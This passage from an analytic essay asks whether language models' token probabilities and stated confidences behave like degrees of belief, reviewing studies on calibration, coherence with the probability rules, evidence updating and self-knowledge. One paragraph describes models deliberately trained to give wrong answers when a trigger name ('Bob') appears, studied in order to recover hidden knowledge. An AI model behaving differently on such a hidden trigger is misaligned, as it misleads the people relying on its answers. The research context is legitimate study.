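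In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) compared prompts containing correct examples with prompts containing incorrect ones. They looked at the model's final answers and, as Luo and colleagues later did, at the predictions its earlier layers would give. The two kinds of prompt led to similar predictions in the early layers, but the predictions diverged sharply at a certain layer. With incorrect examples, accuracy then fell progressively in later layers.

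They found a possible cause in the late layers, where some attention heads (components that carry information from one part of the text to another) copied false information from the examples. Disabling these heads reduced the harmful effect of the later layers.

These results are evidence against reading every output probability as a degree of belief. If the final probability were the model's credence, a few wrong answers to other questions would have changed its credence about a question they had no bearing on. The text-prediction reading easily explains the final answers, but it doesn't by itself explain why the earlier layers gave more accurate ones. Their greater accuracy suggests that the network had information about the right answer that the output no longer showed.

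However, the early layers may give similar predictions for both prompts only because the network hasn't yet used the examples. Their answers could then come from simple associations between words in the question and the likely answer. Halawi and colleagues also studied accuracy rather than calibration, so their results don't show whether the early predictions behave like degrees of belief.

Larger models seem to follow false examples more readily. Jerry Wei and colleagues reported in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) that small models mostly ignored examples with reversed labels, such as a positive film review labelled "negative", while large models could learn the reversed labels and apply them to new cases. Large models are presumably better at judging whether a review is positive, so they weren't giving reversed answers out of ignorance. But a model that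 answers "negative" to a good review may have learned a new use of the word, just as a person can play a game in which "yes" means "no".

A prompt can also change whose answers the model predicts without giving any false examples. It might say that the answers come from a pupil who thinks heavier objects always fall faster. A good predictor of the pupil's answers should then give a high probability to the wrong letter on a question about falling objects, but not on one about French verbs. A degree of belief about physics shouldn't depend on whose answers the model is predicting.

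Mallen and colleagues (2023) built models of this kind for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained them to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Simple classifiers using middle-layer activations could usually still recover the right answer when Bob's name led the model to give a wrong one.

This shows that a network can carry information about the truth while it outputs the answer a mistaken person would give. But the researchers trained the models to make Bob's errors, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary base model handles mistaken authors the same way. The classifiers also learned from correct answers in other prompts, so they show that the information was available but don't establish that the model treated it as its own opinion.

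### Belief plus a model of the writer

A third view combines the two readings. The model estimates which option is true, then adjusts this estimate for how the apparent writer tends to answer. In symbols, the probability of letter $k$ is

$$P(\text{key lists } k) = \sum_t P(t \text{ is true}) \times P(\text{key lists } k \mid t \text{ is true}).$$

The first factor describes the world and the second describes the writer. Suppose a model has a credence of 90% in option B and divides the rest equally among the other three options. The table shows the probabilities it should give each letter for three kinds of writer, if their mistakes are spread equally across the false options.

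| Writer lists the true option | Letter B | Each other letter |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of the time | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 25% of the time (a guesser) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.03 | 0.32 |

When the writer is reliable, the letter probability is close to the credence, so a 70% probability on a normal exam could both predict the key accurately and approximate a degree of belief well. When the writer is always wrong, the model should give B only 3%, but it needs the same information about the subject to do so.

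This view fits the evidence better than either simple reading. It explains why calibrated and accurate answers on new questions require information about the facts, and why false examples or a mistaken author can change the answer. It also explains how models can answer TruthfulQA questions better when the questions come with lettered options, since a list of options suggests a quiz writer who knows the truth, while a bare question could come from any conversation.

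The view has two weaknesses. The copying heads that Halawi and colleagues found needn't represent a writer, since they can copy wrong answers without estimating how reliable someone is. And a model with a separate degree of belief in each option should detect when none of them is true, but Anthropic's models chose "none of the above" far too rarely.

A formula with a factor for truth also doesn't prove that the network computes that factor. The network might have learned many separate rules for predicting answer keys, worksheets and conversations, with information about the facts spread across them. The combined view would be more convincing if the same internal estimate appeared no matter which writer the prompt described, and if changing that estimate changed the model's answers to other questions that depend on the same fact.

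## Other marks of a degree of belief

Someone who is 70% sure that George Washington was the first US president should be 30% sure that he wasn't. Their confidence should stay the same when the question is reworded, change when they read a good source, and depend on what they themselves know. A calibration test checks none of this, because it only compares probabilities with an answer key. Researchers have tested each of these marks separately, though mostly on post-trained models.

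### Asking about X and not X separately

The probabilities of a statement X and of its negation should add up to 1. Renormalising guarantees this within a single lettered question, so a test has to use separate prompts. If a model gives "true" 70% when one prompt asks whether X is true, and 50% when another asks whether "not X" is true, the total is 120%.

Someone with these degrees of belief would lose money by acting on them. They would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if X is true and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it isn't, and get back one dollar for their \$1.20 either way. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Hofweber and colleagues rely on a different argument, published in 1998 by James Joyce, who adds up the squared distances between the probabilities and the truth, as in the Brier score.

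| Probabilities of X and not X | Squared error if X is true | Squared error if X is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The second pair is more accurate whatever the facts are. Joyce proved that any set of probabilities that breaks the rules can be replaced by one that obeys them and is more accurate in every case.

Good calibration doesn't rule out such violations. For example, a model might give 70% to 100 statements, of which 70 are true, and 30% to another 100, of which 30 are true. If it can't judge negated sentences at all, it might give 50% to each of the 200 negations, half of which are true. The model would be perfectly calibrated on the statements, on the negations and on both together, yet its probabilities for each statement and its negation would add up to either 120% or 80%.

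Hofweber and colleagues wouldn't expect a base model to pass the test. Its training text contradicts itself, and a model that reproduces this text well could give both a claim and its negation a probability above 50%. They describe an experiment by Hase and colleagues (2024), who trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text containing a controlled amount of contradiction. The model's internal probabilities appeared to track that amount. Hofweber and colleagues take this largely as a sign that norms of rationality have some effect on models, but the probabilities of a pure text predictor would also track the amount of contradiction.

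### Tests of the probability rules

In early 2024, Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all apparently post-trained, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They instructed each model to reply with a number between 0 and 1, so the probabilities are numbers stated in the replies. The questions covered 24 pairs of events, such as a random day in England being rainy and being cold. For each pair, the researchers asked separately for the probability of each event, of both, of either, and of one without the other.

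They combined the replies into sums that should equal zero. One of them is

$$Z = P(A) + P(B \text{ without } A) - P(A \text{ or } B).$$

For all four models, the sums deviated from zero much as people's do. The deviations were small in sums with equal numbers of plus and minus signs and grew with each extra plus sign. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation that psychologists developed for people. The forecaster has a coherent underlying probability $\theta$, draws $N$ mental samples from it and blends the result with a prior centred on 50%. The average reply is then

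$$\frac{N}{N + 2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N + 2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the prior. With $N = 8$ and $\beta = 1$, this is $0.8\,\theta + 0.1$. If the underlying probabilities in the sum above are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, the replies average 0.42, 0.26 and 0.58, and $Z$ comes out at 0.10.

The same pull towards 50% turns 70% and 30% into 66% and 34%, which still add up to 100%. Checking whether a model's probabilities for X and not X add up to 100% therefore can't detect this kind of distortion, and a model that always answered "50%" would pass.

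If the explanation is right, the models have coherent estimates that their replies distort. But Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival explanation, based on random noise, fits their results about as well. Both explanations assume that the models have coherent underlying probabilities, so neither tests whether they do. The incoherence doesn't show that the models lack degrees of belief either, since people have degrees of belief and make the same errors.

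*Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B, presumably in its post-trained form, about statements and their negations separately. It read the probabilities both from the first token of the reply and from numbers the model stated. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 0.29 for the token probabilities and 0.12 for the stated numbers. The errors also went in opposite directions. By its token probabilities, the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs and "yes" to both in only 4. By its stated numbers, it answered "yes" to both in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10.

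If the model has credences, its credences in a statement and its negation can't both be too low and also both be too high, so at least one of the two readouts misreports them. The stated numbers look better partly because 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. A model that gives one of these values to the statement and the other to the negation gets a total of exactly 1 without making fine distinctions in confidence.

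*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) also found low consistency between statements and their negations in the token probabilities of several model families. On some of its tests, larger models were less consistent than smaller ones, the reverse of what Zhu and Griffiths found for stated numbers.

The newest models do much better when they can calculate. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability. For example, if a patient has a 40% chance of an infection, and a test comes back positive in 90% of infected patients and 20% of others, the chance of a positive test must be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 48%. In the paper's tests, the models had to infer the hidden factor from records in the prompt. The two best models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, missed the required value by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, the logarithm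 of $p/(1-p)$. Near 50%, that is two or three percentage points. The models almost always passed simpler checks, such as whether probabilities add up to 1.

These models reason before they answer, so their probabilities are not comparable with the letter probabilities of a base model. The records also determine an exact answer to every question, so a model that works out each one correctly will be coherent whether or not it has degrees of belief. Asking everything in one conversation makes coherence even easier, because a model that has written 70% for X can subtract that from 100% to get the probability of not-X. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats coherence within a single chat as a weaker requirement than coherence across separate ones.

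### One option in two formats

Base models sometimes seem to give the same answer different probabilities depending on how we ask. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested base models on MMLU, using token probabilities throughout. With lettered options, Gemma 3 4B got about half the questions right and gave its top answers an average probability of roughly 50%. When the researchers asked about each option separately, its calibration error was small but its Brier score was no better than guessing would give. Both can hold only if nearly all the probabilities it gave to "true" stayed close to 25%, so the probabilities of its top answers must have dropped from about 50% to about 25%.

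Some disagreement between the formats would be reasonable, because someone shown a list of options learns that one of them is right. Someone who gives four rival answers 35%, 5%, 5% and 5% when asked about each alone should give them 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% on learning that one of the four is correct. But the ratios between the options should stay the same, so this rescaling can't turn four probabilities near 25% into one of 50% and three of about 17%.

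Llama 3.1 70B did well in both formats, so the failure isn't universal. But averages can reveal only large disagreements. A direct test would compare the two probabilities for each option under several wordings, after allowing for what the list reveals. Potash asked some questions in three wordings for a similar reason, to separate lasting incoherence from noise due to rewording, but tested frontier models.

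### Supporting, conflicting and irrelevant passages

A degree of belief should rise with evidence for the proposition, fall with evidence against it, and be unaffected by anything else. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both post-trained. They gave the models a passage with each question and measured confidence in three ways: as a number the model stated, as the probability of its answer's tokens, and as the share of repeated samples that agreed.

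The questions came from TriviaQA, GSM8K and SciQ, a set of science questions. The table gives results for GPT-4o on 200 SciQ questions. A "lucky" passage contains the right answer but gives a poor reason for it, such as a guess or a vague memory.

| Passage | Stated confidence | Correct, when stating confidence | Token probability | Correct, when reading tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 73% | 0.62 | 71% |
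| Supporting | 0.99 | 92% | 0.80 | 92% |
| Conflicting | 0.88 | 68% | 0.65 | 66% |
| Irrelevant | 0.86 | 70% | 0.57 | 68% |
| Lucky | 0.90 | 88% | 0.83 | 91% |

Supporting passages raised confidence in both models, on all three question sets and by all three measures. Conflicting passages had no consistent effect. They lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence but slightly raised its token probability on SciQ. On GSM8K, they raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's token probability from 0.22 to 0.74 while its accuracy fell from 10% to 3%.

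Kim and colleagues count this as a failure to treat conflicting evidence as Bayesian theories of belief require. However, they measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and the answer can change. Suppose a model is 70% confident that animal cells convert food into energy in mitochondria. It then reads a passage crediting chloroplasts and answers "chloroplasts" with 80% confidence. The recorded confidence rises by 10 points, but the probability of mitochondria falls from 70% to at most 20%, which is how a believer who trusted the passage would respond. Testing the rule would require tracking the probability of one fixed answer.

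The result for irrelevant passages is also ambiguous. They lowered confidence when it should have stayed the same, though passages from a completely different field lowered it less. But the prompt for stated confidence asked for the probability that the guess was correct "based on the given evidence". An irrelevant passage doesn't support any guess, so the model may have given a lower number just because it was following the instruction. The prompt for token probabilities also told the model to answer from the evidence, though it didn't ask for a confidence.

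The lucky passages distinguish the two readings better. They raised GPT-4o's token probability on SciQ more than proper support did, but slightly lowered its stated confidence. Kim and colleagues also compared strong evidence with weak, such as a reputable source with an anonymous post. Stated confidence was higher for the strong evidence, while token probability showed no consistent difference. The models' stated confidence took some account of the reason given for an answer, while their token probability behaved as it would in a predictor of text, since a word from the accompanying passage is a likely answer however poor the reason.

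The results from these two models don't show how a base model would respond. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tests five model families, apparently in their base versions. It measures the correlation between how far each piece of evidence moves a model's probabilities and how far it should move them under Bayes' theorem. The correlation was higher in larger and more capable models.

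A high correlation shows that stronger evidence has a larger effect, but not that the effect is the right size. If evidence is twice as likely when X is true as when it is false, a probability of 50% should rise to 67%. A model that always moved half as far in log-odds would rise only to 59%, yet its log-odds updates would still correlate perfectly with those given by Bayes' theorem.

A person's degree of belief should also equal the degree they expect to have, on average, after seeing new evidence. Someone who is 70% sure of rain can't expect to be 80% sure, on average, after reading the forecast, because then they should be 80% sure already. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes this as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning when the order of the data doesn't matter, and reports that a 2024 study found modern language models violating it on artificial data.

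### Judging its own answers

The remaining mark is self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues had their base models answer open questions, then asked the same models whether each answer was right, using the true/false format they had used for benchmark options. P(True) is their name for the token probability of the letter that stands for "True". The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, grade-school mathematics, short programs and Lambada, in which the model supplies the missing last word of a passage.

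Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically lay near 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, which measures how well P(True) ranks right answers above wrong ones.

This is what we'd expect if the examples mostly show how often a proposed answer is right in this kind of document. If 30% of a model's answers are correct, about six of the 20 examples will end in "True". A text predictor can use that rate to set the general level of its probabilities. The ranking must have another source, and since it was already present with few examples, the model already had some information about which answers were right.

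Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of others. Models of every size could more easily classify answers as right or wrong when smaller models had written them. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or that it is overconfident about them. A model produces an answer because it rates that answer as likely, so it already rates its own mistakes as plausible. A base model also can't normally distinguish text it wrote from other text in its prompt, so P(True) is a judgment about the answer rather than about the model itself.

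Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them improved the results, especially for short answers. When most of the five agree, the shared answer is more likely to be correct. Anyone who reads the list can see that agreement, so the improvement doesn't require access to the model's internal state.

### Predicting whether it knows

Kadavath and colleagues studied self-knowledge more directly by training models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They added a new output to a base model and had the model answer each training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training data contained the question 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". They then trained the whole network to predict these labels. P(IK) therefore comes from the added output of a fine-tuned model, not from answer-token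 probabilities or a number stated in the model's text.

After training on TriviaQA, the largest model's P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86. Without further training, it also ranked arithmetic problems well (0.93) but did worse on programs (0.69) and Lambada (0.61). Its calibration on new tasks was often poor. A model can also score well without knowledge in the usual sense. Owain Evans pointed out to the researchers that a model asked for a composite number up to 100 will be right about three quarters of the time if it picks at random.

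P(IK) depended on the rest of the prompt as well as the question. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%, but it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question. On mathematics problems, hints that led to the solution raised P(IK) more than faulty ones, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it. However, an article containing the answer makes a question easier for any reader, so P(IK) could still be an estimate of difficulty.

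### Two models that know different things

A model usually knows the answers to easy questions and not to hard ones. A model that recognised easy questions could therefore be calibrated without detecting anything about its own knowledge, provided its accuracy roughly matched the level its training data implied. But difficulty doesn't fully determine what a model knows, since one model can answer some questions that an equally capable model can't.

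Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with 12 billion parameters and the same architecture. They had pretrained model A on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B on one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. Each model then learned to predict its own success on TriviaQA. The test set had 650 questions that only A answered correctly and 826 that only B did.

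| Mean P(IK) | Only A was right | Only B was right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions that it alone could answer. Shared difficulty can't explain this, because if the questions in the left column were easier for both models, both should have rated them higher, but B rated them lower. Each model's P(IK) must therefore contain some information about that model.

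The gaps are only 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. Even if the individual scores, which lie between 0 and 1, were as spread out as possible, these gaps would be more than two standard errors from zero, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But a model with perfect knowledge of its own abilities would have a gap many times larger. Most of what P(IK) measures seems to be common to both models, such as how obscure a question is.

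The table also doesn't show how the models got the information. Each had learned from its own record of right and wrong answers, which might show, for instance, that A is good at opera and bad at football. An outsider with the same record could learn that too. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues trained both models on both records and measured the AUROC.

| | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
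|---|---|---|
| Starting from A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| Starting from B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

If a model had special access to its own knowledge, it should predict its own success better than the other model does. B predicted its own success better than A did, but A only tied with B in predicting A's success. B may have been a slightly better predictor in general, and each model may also have had a small advantage in predicting itself. An advantage of about 0.013 from each source would produce these numbers.

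*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) ran a similar comparison on MMLU with two larger models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, after training them to predict correctness. Qwen predicted Llama's successes better than Llama did. The study concludes that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness and that the predictor's strength matters more. That fits the small gaps in Anthropic's test, but a comparison over all questions can easily miss self-knowledge. If two models are both right or both wrong on 90% of the questions, a predictor of general difficulty can do well on those, and knowledge of one model helps only on the other 10%.

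Other evidence suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. But the paper concerns written explanations, and a model might be able to explain its choices without being able to tell which are correct. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites work in which, when a model answered falsely after retrieving incorrect knowledge, its internal states were indistinguishable from those behind correct answers.

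Some self-knowledge is also compatible with the text-prediction reading. Which answers a base model can work out depends on what it retained from its training, so two base models that predict the same answer key should be uncertain about different questions. A larger gap between A and B would have been better evidence that the probabilities reflect what each model knows, but would not have shown that this knowledge consists of beliefs.
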